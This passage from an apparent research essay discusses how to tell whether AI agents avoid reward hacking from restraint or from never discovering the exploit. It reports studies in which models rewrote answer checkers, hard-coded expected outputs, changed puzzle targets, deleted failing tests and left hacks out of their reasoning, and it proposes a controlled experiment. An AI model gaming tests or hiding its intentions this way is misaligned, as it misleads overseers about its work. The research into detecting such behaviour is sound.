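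So the demonstrations made the difference, though they could have done so by raising c, a or both. The researchers also varied the share of hacks in a fixed set of 2,000 solutions:

| Model | 5% hacks | 10% or 20% hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | About 80% cheating | About 80% cheating |
| Qwen2.5-3B | About 19% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | About 40% | 45–52% |

A larger share of hacks in the demonstrations only made Llama start cheating sooner, as we would expect if the demonstrations just helped it find the exploit faster. The Qwen models' cheating levelled off at a lower rate when they had seen fewer hacks, and the timing of discovery doesn't easily explain a lasting difference. The demonstrations may have affected both when these models found the exploit and how attractive it was to them.

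The demonstrations also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B nearly always replaced the function that checks the answer with one that returns "True", which was one of o4-mini's tricks. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat without any demonstrations, changed the puzzle instead. In one attempt, it couldn't make 57 out of 6, 83, 96 and 10, so it decided there might be a mistake in the problem and changed the target to 175, which it could make. If researchers had measured only how often the models rewrote the check, they would have concluded that this model never cheated. Its reasoning also leaves some doubt about whether it understood it was cheating.

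After reinforcement learning, some of the models cheated on a different set of programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38%. The model had learned to replace the checking function in the puzzles, but here it mostly cheated by storing the expected answers in its program. Khalifa and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit rewards rather than one technique. If they are right, showing an agent an exploit and then continuing to train it can create the disposition the test is meant to measure. Most of the effect may come from the reinforcement learning, since Qwen3-8B cheated on only 3% of its passing solutions after fine-tuning but 17% after reinforcement learning.

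The instructions could also have made the models more willing to edit the test. The models were asked for edited versions of both files and told they would be rewarded only if the test passed. Someone given these instructions might reasonably think that changing the test file was allowed. The six models that didn't learn to cheat without demonstrations therefore passed a somewhat harder evaluation than if the instructions had forbidden changing the file, though this still doesn't show that cheating had occurred to them.

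Khalifa and colleagues then added a description of the loophole to the prompt during training, and Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated in nearly 100% of their attempts. When the researchers removed the description, the cheating almost disappeared, even though the models had by then used the exploit thousands of times. The models could clearly carry out the exploit, and we have no reason to think they had acquired a disposition against using it. Training had probably made them use it only when the description was present. A model that rarely hacks without a hint may therefore have fully mastered the exploit and have no restraint.

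### Agents that cannot read

An agent trained without human data can't read a prompt or a document. If researchers gave a hint only to the text-pretrained agent, they would add another difference between the agents. They need to show both agents the exploit in a way that doesn't rely on language.

Researchers could start some rollouts right beside the exploit, for example on the square next to the one that triggers it in a maze. If 1% of rollouts start there, each batch of 256 will contain two or three of them. An agent that moves at random in one of four directions will step onto the triggering square in a quarter of those rollouts, or about twice in every three batches. The agent would then almost certainly find the exploit during a normal training run.

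An agent that steps onto the square for the first time doesn't know what the square does, so it isn't deciding to cheat. An agent that steps away may not know either. The agent's choice becomes informative only after it has received the exploit's reward a few times, and by then the updates may already have made it more likely to use the exploit. Researchers should compare its early choices with what it would do by chance, and record how they change after each reward.

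A different starting point can also influence a text-pretrained agent in an unintended way. Suppose it begins the invoice task with a record showing that it has already deleted one of the failing tests. It may go on to delete more because the record makes that likely, even if it would never have deleted the first one. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, models that hacked once in a rollout almost always did so again. A better test would start with the test file open but unchanged and the program file open beside it, so that the honest repair is as easy to reach as the exploit.

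Researchers could also insert successful rollouts from another agent into the training data. *Countdown-Code* comes closest to testing this, although its models could already read, and they learned from the demonstrations before reinforcement learning began. Inserting rollouts teaches the agent how to perform the exploit as well as that it earns reward. If an inserted exploit is the only success in its group, it has a large advantage, and the update directly increases the probability of its actions.

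Some agents have a separate network that predicts how much reward each situation will lead to. Researchers could train only that network on the inserted rollouts. The agent would then have a record of the exploit's value without having practised it, which would be closer to giving it information. Further training would change the agent's behaviour too, because such agents use the predictions to adjust what they do, but researchers could test the agent before then.

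An equivalent of permission is much harder to find. An agent pretrained on telescope records may have no notion of a rule, so it can't be given permission to break one. Researchers could remove a penalty for using the exploit, but that would change the agent's reward, which permission is supposed to leave unchanged. In the matched comparison, they may be able to give both agents the same information but give permission only to the one that can read.

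A harmless trick would make a useful control for both agents. Suppose renaming an unused file also earned the full reward, and researchers revealed this trick and the deletion of the tests in the same way and equally often. If the text-pretrained agent soon began renaming the file but still left the tests alone, slow learning would be a poor explanation. An agent that can't tell cheating from other ways of earning reward should learn both tricks at about the same speed, if both are equally easy to carry out.

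## Tests that measure discovery without revealing the exploit

Telling an agent about an exploit or demonstrating it can change how willing the agent is to use it. Researchers can instead estimate c, the chance that the exploit comes up during a rollout, from the ordinary behaviour of an uninformed agent. The matched comparison needs this estimate for both agents, so it matters whether a method works on an agent without language.

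### What a clean record rules out

The simplest method is to run the agent many times and count the exploits. If the exploit's rate is q, the chance of n clean rollouts is (1 − q)^n, and setting this to 5% gives

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 3,000 rollouts contain no exploits, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, at 95% confidence. At any higher rate, researchers would have had a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one.

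At that rate, an exploit would appear about 100 times in a training run of 100,000 rollouts. To be equally confident that it would appear less than once on average, researchers would need to see 300,000 rollouts without it.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem in a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand. It fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so random testing would have needed more episodes than training itself to have a 95% chance of catching one fall. The researchers also compared 50 versions of the agent, saved at different points in training. Random testing couldn't rank 36 of them because they never fell during the tests. Two agents with clean records on the invoice task could likewise have very different base rates.

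Counting exploits works on any agent, since a program can check whether the test file has changed. But a record with no exploits sets an upper bound only on q, the product of c and a. The 3/n rule can also bound c, but only if researchers can recognise the rollouts in which the exploit came up and the agent declined it.

The rule also doesn't cover tasks unlike those in the sample, and an agent that hardly ever hacks might hack often on one task in 50,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such cases. They estimate the probability p that each test question produces some unwanted behaviour and convert it into a score, −ln(−ln p). The highest scores tend to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of questions, so they fit a line to the top ten and extend it. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000,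 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological instructions were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also forecast power-seeking actions.

The same method could forecast hacking across many more tasks than researchers can test, but it would still forecast q, not c. Jones and colleagues also mostly measured the probability of a particular answer they had written in advance, so researchers would already need to know the exploit. The extrapolation doesn't need language if the agent assigns probabilities to its actions.

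### Making the exploit more common by a known amount

Importance sampling is a way to estimate the probability of a rare event without waiting for it. Researchers make the event more common in their tests, then give each occurrence less weight to correct for this. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compares it to adversarial training, which also finds examples of a behaviour faster by concentrating on the inputs most likely to cause it. The estimate is

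$$\hat q = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{g(y_i)}$$

where m is the number of test rollouts and yᵢ is the way rollout i begins. The researchers choose that beginning with probability g(yᵢ), and it would have arisen without them with probability p(yᵢ). Eᵢ is 1 if the rollout contains the exploit and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose that in one rollout out of 10,000, an agent begins its reasoning by noting that the test file is editable, and that it deletes the tests in 40% of those rollouts. This happens in 0.004% of all rollouts, so researchers would need 25,000 rollouts on average to see it once. If they supply that beginning in half of 100 test rollouts, they should see about 20 exploits. Each has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is 20 × 0.0002/100, or 0.004%, which matches the actual rate.

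The method can greatly underestimate the rate if the agent has another route to the exploit. Suppose that the agent begins 10% of its rollouts by running the tests, and that 1% of those rollouts end with the tests deleted. The true rate is then 0.104%. If the researchers' beginnings rarely include running the tests, they will probably miss this route and still estimate 0.004%, which is 26 times too low.

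Uesato and colleagues used importance sampling on agents without language. They trained a network to predict how likely a humanoid agent was to fall, given its starting position, using records of earlier versions that fell more often. They then tested mainly the risky positions and corrected the estimated fall rate for that selection. To get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence, they needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000. In a driving simulator, they needed 750 instead of 11,000.

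This approach assumes that the earlier agents failed in ways similar to the final one. To study an exploit, researchers would need related agents that use it more often, such as one from another training run that has learned it. The approach would work poorly if that agent reached the exploit from situations that the tested agent rarely encounters.

### Borrowed reasoning

In 2026, EleutherAI applied importance sampling to reward hacking by GPT-OSS 20B. The researchers chose how the model's written reasoning would begin, using a method they call reasoning interpolation:

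1. Fine-tune a copy of the model, the donor, on coding problems followed immediately by exploits, with no reasoning in between.
2. Have the donor solve problems with reasoning. It still exploited the answer checker about 34% of the time, and its reasoning generally revealed that it meant to.
3. Put the first few words of this reasoning at the start of the original model's reasoning, and let that model carry on.

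The examples used to train the donor contain no reasoning, so its reasoning should still resemble what the original model would write. This seems to have worked. At the start of training, five-word openings from the donor led to an exploit 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for those written by Claude. Openings from a Qwen donor did almost as well at 3.8%, but GPT-OSS was trillions of times less likely to write a typical one.

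EleutherAI trained GPT-OSS on some types of exploit from its djinn coding problems and used others for testing. The researchers compared the estimates with the rates they found by running the model without borrowed reasoning, usually 64 times per problem:

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
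| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. The early estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. At checkpoint 15, someone relying on the estimate would have expected one exploit in 20 million rollouts, but the model was producing one in about 220. They might have concluded that the model would never discover the exploits in a normal training run. The 110% estimate at checkpoint 100 is impossible as a probability and shows how noisy the weights can be.

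EleutherAI attributes the early errors to a kind of exploit that openings borrowed from the donor's reasoning rarely produced. Most early exploits followed ordinary reasoning that happened to end in a program the faulty checker accepted, whereas the donor's reasoning starts out looking for an exploit.

The trend in the estimates was more useful. The researchers calculated how fast the estimate for each type of exploit rose over the first two or three checkpoints, and used that rate to predict whether the model would eventually use that type in more than 10% of its attempts. In the better of two versions of this test, the estimate had risen faster in all six cases that passed 10% than in any of the ten that didn't. Reasoning from the Qwen donor gave worse predictions, and Claude's reasoning did no better than chance.

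But EleutherAI warns that the prediction task was easy. Eight of the ten negative cases came from models that hadn't trained on exploits, so the task was mostly to distinguish those models from one that had. The researchers also used fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning because it was cheaper and more predictable, so the model learned from exploits it was given and didn't have to find any itself. Every problem also contained a hint about its exploit, so the measured rates may be higher than they would be for an agent with no hints.

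The donor also has to train on examples of the exploits under study, so researchers could use this method to estimate how often an agent deletes tests, but not how often it finds a bug nobody knows about yet, as the Q*bert bug once was.

Reasoning interpolation could still help separate c from a, because it measures how likely the model is to write an opening and how often it then hacks. If the openings only mentioned the flaw, the first measurement would be evidence about c and the second about a. EleutherAI's openings come from a model that is already trying to exploit the checker, so they may supply motivation as well as the idea. For the invoice task, researchers could stop the borrowed reasoning just after it mentions that the test file is editable.

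An agent pretrained on telescope records has no written reasoning to borrow. But the formula doesn't require words, so researchers could use a donor agent's first few actions instead.

### What the agent writes while it works

An agent's written reasoning can provide direct evidence that it considered an exploit and declined it. Suppose the text-pretrained agent writes in 200 of 1,000 rollouts that it could edit the tests but shouldn't, and repairs the function every time. By the 3/n rule, its chance of hacking after writing this is below about 1.5%. Non-discovery is a poor explanation for its clean record, because the exploit came up in at least a fifth of the rollouts.

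If none of the 1,000 rollouts mentions the tests, we learn much less. EleutherAI searched the reasoning before successful exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the 56 exploits had no such word in their reasoning. By checkpoint 44, only 16.7% of 192 exploits had none, and the first such word typically appeared 41% of the way through. Agents can therefore find and use an exploit without mentioning it, so the lack of a mention doesn't show that they found nothing.

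EleutherAI thinks most of the early exploits were accidental. If so, the reasoning may have been accurate, since the model didn't know what it was doing. In other experiments, models knowingly used hints without mentioning them. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes tests by Chen and colleagues, who put six kinds of hints in their prompts. Models that used a hint disclosed it in well under 20% of cases. Rewarding correct answers made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon stopped.

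*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that reinforcement learning can make models rely more on shortcuts without a matching rise in how often they disclose them. Punishing suspicious reasoning can make the problem worse. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes agents that learned to hide their intentions when training optimized what they wrote too strongly. Researchers who use an agent's reasoning to measure discovery should avoid training on it in this way.

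An agent's failure to mention an exploit is stronger evidence of non-discovery for complex exploits than for simple ones. According to *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models often reveal their intentions when a hack takes several steps of reasoning, but frequently say nothing about simpler hacks. An agent could easily consider deleting a failing test without writing anything down, since that takes one command, but it would be hard for it to work out silently which stray byte crashes the test program.

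These findings are mostly about whether models report something they did. A model that rejects an exploit might be more likely to mention it because there is no wrongdoing to conceal. But it might also be less likely to, since it took no action that needs explaining. The 20% figure therefore may not apply to exploits that an agent considers and declines.

### Signs of knowledge inside the network

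A probe is a simple formula used to look for information in a network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. It might detect knowledge that the agent doesn't express. Beigi and colleagues built a probe for each of the three abilities that their direct questions tested, such as explaining how a hacked program gets past the faulty tests.

They recorded the model's activations just before it answered the questions. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers from 0 to 5. For each ability, the researchers subtracted the average activations before low-scoring answers from the average before high-scoring ones. This gives a direction v, and the probe measures how far any new activations h point along it:

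$$s = \frac{v \cdot h}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The three abilities appeared in the same order in the activations as in the answers, and all of them appeared well before hacking took hold:

| Ability | Step at which the probe detected it | Step at which answers showed it |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a program is correct | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting whether the tests will accept it | 43 | 47 |
| Explaining how it gets past the tests | 96 | 103 |
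| Sustained hacking, for comparison | – | 164 |

The probes also gave high scores when the model's written reasoning left out what it could explain when asked. Removing the three directions from the activations lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points and barely changed accuracy on ordinary programming. But the model also wrote fewer partly correct programs that passed the faulty tests, and more programs that failed. The directions therefore seem to carry information about the tests in general, as well as about exploits.

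Beigi and colleagues' direct questions can also reveal differences between models. These are the results for four of them at the end of training:

| Model | Share of hacks it could explain fully | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 10% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 82% | 48% |

The smallest Qwen model hacked rarely and understood few of the hacks, so its low hacking rate is little evidence of restraint. The Llama model understood more of the hacks than the largest Qwen model tested but hacked less. Beigi and colleagues suggest that its safety training partly suppressed hacking. That would be restraint, though Llama may also have come up with the exploits less often while working.

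Neither the questions nor the probes can settle this, because both test the model after showing it a finished hack. Beigi and colleagues had a good reason to do this, since a probe run while the model wrote its own program might only have detected the exploit it was already writing. To estimate c, researchers would have to run the probe during ordinary rollouts, including those without exploits. They could first check the probe on rollouts where they gave the agent either a hint or an irrelevant sentence. As long as they question a copy of the agent and keep its answers out of training, the test won't reveal the exploit to the agent.

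Beigi and colleagues built their probes using questions that a network pretrained on telescope records can't answer. Researchers could instead compare the network's activations just before it uses an exploit with those in similar situations where no exploit is available. But a probe built this way might detect only that the test file is open, not whether the agent has learned that editing it increases reward.

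If an agent has a separate network for predicting reward, that network may be easier to interpret. If it predicts more reward when the failing tests are missing, the agent has probably learned something about the exploit. The network's predictions for situations the agent has never encountered could be almost arbitrary, so researchers should check them against the training records.

### Recording how close the agent gets

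Behavioural logs can provide evidence of discovery even when an agent can't report what it has learned. In the invoice task, researchers could record when the agent opens the test file, when it reads the code that calculates the reward, and when it first receives a reward for deleting tests. If none of these events occurs, the agent has had little chance to learn about the exploit. If it has received the reward many times, it is hard to argue that it hasn't discovered the exploit.

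Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) show in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* why these events need separate records. For each task, they openly placed a complete solution in the agent's folder or mentioned it in the help text for the agent's commands. They then recorded whether the solution appeared on the agent's screen and whether the agent opened or ran it.

| Tasks | Attempts in which the agent saw the solution | Attempts in which it used the solution |
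|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench: work at a command line | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified: software repairs | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld: everyday tasks in simulated apps | Over 90% | At most 6% |

In AppWorld, GPT-OSS 120B saw the help text in 97.54% of attempts and used the solution in 0.53%. If we count every sighting as discovery, c is about 0.98 and a is about 0.005, which looks like strong self-control. But a language model that checked the agents' reasoning after each sighting usually found no mention of the solution. Engländer and colleagues conclude that the agents ignored the solution, rather than rejecting it because they suspected a trap or preferred to do the work themselves.

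Reasoning can omit a lot, so the lack of any mention doesn't prove that the agents hadn't noticed the solutions. But deliberate refusal is less likely given that, on Terminal-Bench, GPT-OSS used 18% of the solutions it saw with little reasoning and 46% with a lot. The agents also used solutions much more readily when the researchers put them in the prompt or in the first step of the agent's reasoning, although a solution in the prompt could also look like permission to use it.

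On the software repairs, giving an agent a file editor made it less likely to use a solution it had seen, in every configuration tested. The model's parameters hadn't changed, so *a*, when calculated from logs, depends on the agent's tools as well as its disposition.

The researchers also report the chance that at least one of k attempts reveals the solution. If d out of n recorded attempts did so, the estimate for a task is

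$$1 - \binom{n-d}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

For example, if an agent opens the test file in two of ten attempts, a random sample of five of those attempts has a 78% chance of including at least one in which it opened the file. Researchers could calculate this for both agents in the matched comparison, since it requires only a record of what each agent opened.

Logs can also show whether an agent explores poorly in general. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, placed agents on grid maps where an agent had to visit a square to learn what it contained. The agent had to complete other tasks in the right order before it could reach the final goal. Exploitation here means acting on what the agent already knows, not reward hacking.

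At each step, a program works out which squares are worth heading for. If the agent knows of no task that it can complete, it needs to explore. If it has found the final goal and met the requirements, it should go there. In between, it may have good reasons to do either. A move counts as an error if it gets the agent no closer to any worthwhile square. When there are several such squares, an agent could wander between them forever while always getting closer to one, so the program also watches for repetition. It adds up

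$$S = \text{loops} + \text{extra crossings} + \text{extra visits}$$

since the agent last made progress, and counts an error whenever S rises. The first term is the number of closed loops in the agent's path. The others count each time the agent crosses between the same two squares, or visits the same square, more than twice. This allows for ordinary backtracking.

Among 13 language models, those that made fewer exploration errors succeeded much more often, while exploitation errors had almost no relation to success. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded every time, but Gemini visited more unfamiliar squares in the second half of its attempts. If one of those squares had contained an exploit, Gemini might have been more likely to find it, despite their equal scores.

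Park and colleagues had removed all meaningful names from the tasks so that knowledge from pretraining couldn't help. When they put some back, in a task about cooking pasta, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45% and it made fewer exploration errors. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite succeeded 25% of the time with or without the names, but made about a third more exploration errors with them. This is a small test, but it suggests that researchers could change only the names in a task to measure how familiar words affect exploration.

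The agents in this study were all language models, but the error measure uses only their movements and the map, so it would also work on an agent without language. It can't show whether an agent found an exploit, because an efficient agent may reach the goal without going near the exploit. To find that out, researchers would also have to log visits to the exploit's square. They should also be careful about comparing error rates between agents, since each rate depends on the situations the agent's own path led to.

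*Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) measures how much reward an agent missed because of what it hadn't discovered. The method calculates the most reward an ideal decision-maker could have earned using only what the agent had found. In one example, an agent earned 12 points less than the best possible total. It missed three of those points because of what it hadn't discovered, and it could have earned the other nine with what it had found.

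This calculation doesn't require language either, but it does require an environment simple enough for researchers to work out the ideal choice. Suppose an agent in the invoice task can't repair the program, has read the test file and the scoring code, and finishes with a reward of 0. The ideal decision-maker would have deleted the tests and earned 1. The calculation would therefore count the missing point as poor use of what the agent knew, whether the agent had refused to cheat or had overlooked the opportunity.

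## An experiment that separates the two explanations

Researchers could test whether an agent is restrained or just hasn't found an exploit by revealing the exploit to some copies of the agent and not to others. To find out what text pretraining contributes, they would have to run this test on two agents that differ only in their pretraining data. Several studies have already swapped the pretraining data while keeping the later training the same.

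### Swapping the pretraining data

The networks in *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?* learned to control simulated bodies, such as a hopping leg, from recordings of earlier attempts. Some began with random parameters, while others had first learned to predict text or images. *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) ran a similar comparison and added networks that had learned to predict meaningless symbols. In one version, each symbol depended on the one before it, with probabilities that the researchers had drawn at random. In another, the symbols were independent of one another. A score of 0 means moving at random and 100 means moving as well as an expert:

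| Pretraining | Average over 9 sets of recordings (2022) | Average over 12 sets of recordings (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 67.7 |
| Wikipedia | 78.3 | 69.9 |
| A larger collection of text (GPT-2) | 80.1 | – |
| Images | 3.7 | – |
| Symbols that depend on the previous one | – | 73.6 |
| Independent symbols | – | 71.3 |

Scores are comparable only within a column, because the two studies used different recordings and measured performance at different points in training. The symbols contained no knowledge, yet they helped more than Wikipedia did. The researchers suspect that pretraining helped by making the later training run more smoothly. So when text pretraining improves an agent's performance, the agent may not have learned anything useful from the text's content.

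Both studies only partly matched the networks they compared. In the 2022 study, the Wikipedia network had the same number of parameters as the one without pretraining, but GPT-2 had 144 times as many. The text-pretrained networks also had extra training objectives. The 2023 study kept the settings identical wherever possible and repeated each comparison with 20 random seeds, but it gave the Wikipedia network four times as many pretraining updates as the symbol networks.

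Training the agents with identical settings can also make the comparison unfair. *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality* suggests that networks pretrained on images do badly partly because their updates are unusually large and the training procedure cuts large updates down to a fixed size. If the telescope agent had the same problem, researchers might mistake the effect of a badly chosen setting for an effect of the data. It would be fairer to give each agent the same budget for finding settings that suit it.

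A follow-up by Zhao, Xu and colleagues, *Unveiling Markov Heads in Pretrained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024, presented in 2025), shows that the benefit of text pretraining depends on the task and the network. They found that parts of GPT-2 attend almost entirely to the latest input, and that later training doesn't change this. That helps with running and hopping but hurts in mazes, where the agent has to remember where it has been. In the largest maze, an agent that started from GPT-2 needed 257 steps on average, compared with 195 for one without pretraining. Two other text-pretrained networks didn't match GPT-2's gains at running and hopping. An agent could therefore miss an exploit because of how its particular network handles memory, so a fair test needs several networks of each kind.

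In robotics, *LA4VLA* (2026) changed only the pretraining within each comparison and kept the network design, training budget, settings, task data and fine-tuning the same. This is close to the matching our comparison needs. But all of these studies measured the agents' performance rather than their dispositions, and the agents learned from data that someone else had collected.

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small language models from scratch on different mixtures of mathematical text, then let them explore through reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems. Three datasets each had a recognisable style of solution, and the models usually settled on one style during reinforcement learning. One model began by writing 62% of its solutions in the style of OpenMathInstruct1 and 28% in the style of TinyGSM, but ended up using TinyGSM's style almost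 exclusively. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model began with a similar split but settled on OpenMathInstruct1's style, and its accuracy fell.

So pretraining can affect what an agent ends up doing even if its first attempts look the same. Model size also mattered. Models with 1 billion parameters tended to write solutions in ordinary language, while those with 150 million tended to write code, so a result at one size may not hold at another.

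*Alignment Pretraining* comes closest to measuring dispositions. Its models chose between a good and a bad action in 4,174 imagined situations. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data reduced the share of bad choices from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on questions that the added documents didn't cover. Non-discovery can't explain the difference, because each question stated both options. But the models' later training used example answers and preferences between answers, with no exploration. Geodesic Research, the organisation behind the study, is now working on how to make such dispositions last through reinforcement learning.

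### A proposal for the invoice task

The experiment proposed here combines a swap of pretraining data with a test in which non-discovery can't explain a refusal. Both agents choose from a short menu of actions, such as opening a file, changing an entry, deleting an entry and running the tests. The honest repair and the deletion of the failing tests each take four actions, so neither is the lazier choice. The experiment has five steps:

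1. Pretrain ten networks of the same size from scratch, five on human text and five on telescope records.
2. Use simple puzzles to teach all ten to use the menu and to learn from recordings of what earned a reward. Then train them to repair invoice programs, with the tests stored outside the folder where no agent can reach them.
3. Make two copies of each agent, and teach one of them a signal for allowed and forbidden acts.
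4. Stop all training, put the test file in the folder, and run the agents with and without information about the exploit and permission to use it.
5. Restart reinforcement learning without information or permission, to see whether the agents reproduce the original gap in hacking.

Step 4 has to come before step 5 because a few rewards for deleting tests could change the dispositions the experiment is meant to measure. The networks would also have to be small. Each model in *Alignment Pretraining* had 6.9 billion parameters and took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, so ten of that size would be expensive.

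Researchers could add a third group of networks pretrained on artificial patterns. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) generated such data from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change over time according to their neighbours' states. The data's statistics resemble those of language. Training briefly on these patterns before the usual training on text improved language modelling by up to 6%, and helped more than training first on about ten times as much extra text. These models were all later trained on text, so we don't know how they would have behaved without it. But for an agent pretrained on non-human data, the patterns might be a better start than telescope records.

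Researchers inform an agent about the exploit by showing it a recording in which a simulated disk fault deletes the failing tests and the final run earns a reward of 1. An uninformed agent instead sees a fault that deletes an unused file, followed by a reward of 0. Because the tests are deleted by accident, the informed agent sees no cheating agent to imitate and has less reason to think that somebody approves of the exploit.

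Permission is harder to convey, since the telescope agent can't read. In the signal lessons, some objects in each puzzle have a dot on them. A circle at the top of the screen means the agent may change dotted objects freely, and a square means that changing one forfeits the reward. Half of the copies learn the opposite meanings, in case text pretraining has given either shape an association. In the invoice task, the test file and several irrelevant files always have dots, so the dots don't single out the exploit. The shape that means permission allows the agent to change these files, and its absence leaves the matter open. The other shape is used only to check that the agents have learned the lesson.

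Teaching a model a signal that previously meant nothing has some precedent. The researcher Young describes using synthetic documents to teach a large language model that a newly invented token marks a mode in which AI systems can misbehave, and that they behave well otherwise. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that documents could influence what a model learned from reinforcement learning if they taught a new association, but not if they had to override an old one. Permission in a prompt limited the spread of misbehaviour from reward hacking, whereas beliefs taught through documents didn't. Giving one agent permission through documents and the other through a symbol would therefore be unwise.

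### What the signal lessons might teach

The lessons could themselves create a disposition. An agent that has lost rewards for touching dotted objects may avoid them even when no square is present. If that happens to both agents, the telescope agent will hack less than it otherwise would, and the gap between them will shrink. The text-pretrained agent may also connect the square with what it has read about rules, while the telescope agent treats it only as a sign that some actions go unrewarded. Equal scores on the puzzles therefore wouldn't show that the two agents had learned the same thing.

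An agent might also learn the wrong cue. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of an agent that learned to run to the right instead of looking for a coin, because the coin had always been at the right-hand end. The dotted objects should therefore appear in varied places. If changing them always solved the puzzle when a circle was present, the agent could learn from the circle where to look as well as what it may do. So in half of the puzzles with a circle, changing a dotted object should achieve nothing.

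The most important comparison doesn't need the signal. Researchers can give information but not permission to the copies that didn't receive the lessons, and use the trained copies to check the effect of permission.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose the exploit comes up in 10% of the uninformed telescope agent's rollouts, and that the recording raises this to 90% for either agent. Suppose also that an agent with no objection to the exploit takes it 60% of the time it comes up. The text-pretrained agent hacks in only 0.1% of its rollouts without information or permission. These are invented figures, but they show what would follow from each explanation:

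| Agent | Neither | Permission only | Information only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telescope agent | 6% | 6% | 54% | 54% |
| Text-pretrained agent, if restrained | 0.1% | 6% | 0.9% | 54% |
| Text-pretrained agent, if it hasn't discovered the exploit | 0.1% | 0.1% | 54% | 54% |
| Text-pretrained agent, if a mixture of the two | 0.1% | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

Comparing the two agents' hacking rates under "information only" distinguishes the explanations. The text-pretrained agent will still hack far less than the telescope agent if it is restrained, but the gap will disappear if it simply hadn't discovered the exploit.

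The same comparison can show how much each explanation contributes to a mixture. Let R₀ be the telescope agent's hacking rate divided by the text-pretrained agent's when neither has any information, and let R₁ be the same ratio when both are informed. Since a hacking rate is c × a,

$$R_0 = \frac{c_N}{c_T}\times\frac{a_N}{a_T}, \qquad R_1 = \frac{a_N}{a_T}, \qquad \frac{R_0}{R_1} = \frac{c_N}{c_T}$$

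where N stands for the non-human-data agent, which here is the telescope agent, and T for the text-pretrained one. In the mixture, R₀ is 60 and R₁ is about 7.7, so R₀/R₁ is also about 7.7 and the two explanations contribute equally. The calculation assumes that the recording makes the exploit come up equally often for both agents and doesn't change their willingness to use it.

The deciding comparison also needs relatively few rollouts. With 1,000 rollouts each, a restrained agent would hack about 9 times and the telescope agent about 540 times. Measuring R₀ would take many more, because an uninformed text-pretrained agent would hack only about once in 1,000 rollouts. The experiment uses five agents of each kind because extra rollouts from one network can't show whether another network with the same pretraining would behave similarly. If pretraining made no difference, all five text-pretrained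 agents would hack less than all five telescope agents in only one of 252 experiments.

If the text-pretrained agent rarely hacked even with information and permission, it might object strongly to hacking despite the permission, or it might not have understood the recording. The control with a harmless trick, such as renaming an unused file, would help tell these explanations apart.

If both agents hacked often when informed, the text-pretrained agent might have taken the recording as permission after all. Varying the recording would help to check this. If permission alone greatly increased hacking, the circle might have prompted the agent to look at the dotted files. A log of the files it opened would show whether it looked at them.

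Even if the agent behaved as restraint predicts, we wouldn't know whether it objects to cheating or just expects to be caught. Højmark and colleagues measure how much a model seeks reward by giving it contrasting beliefs. Researchers could similarly teach some copies of the text-pretrained agent that a reviewer checks every test file, and teach other copies that nobody does. If only the first group refused to cheat, we should attribute the refusals to the expected review rather than to an objection to cheating.

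### Exploits that people wouldn't think of

A second part of the experiment would vary how strange the exploits seem to people. If pretraining on human text steers an agent away from strange strategies, the gap between the agents should widen as the exploits get stranger.

Researchers would build perhaps a dozen exploits into the invoice task. For example, an agent might delete the failing tests, set the number of tests to zero, or give an invoice a date in 1969, which makes the test program skip all the others. Each exploit should take the same number of menu actions, and an agent choosing actions at random should complete each equally often. EleutherAI's 26 types of exploit would need changes, because some are much harder than others.

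Before any agent attempts the task, a group of programmers would list all the ways they can think of to get the reward without repairing the program. Making the list beforehand avoids hindsight bias. A second group would rate how plausible it is that a person might try each exploit, and how dishonest the exploit seems.

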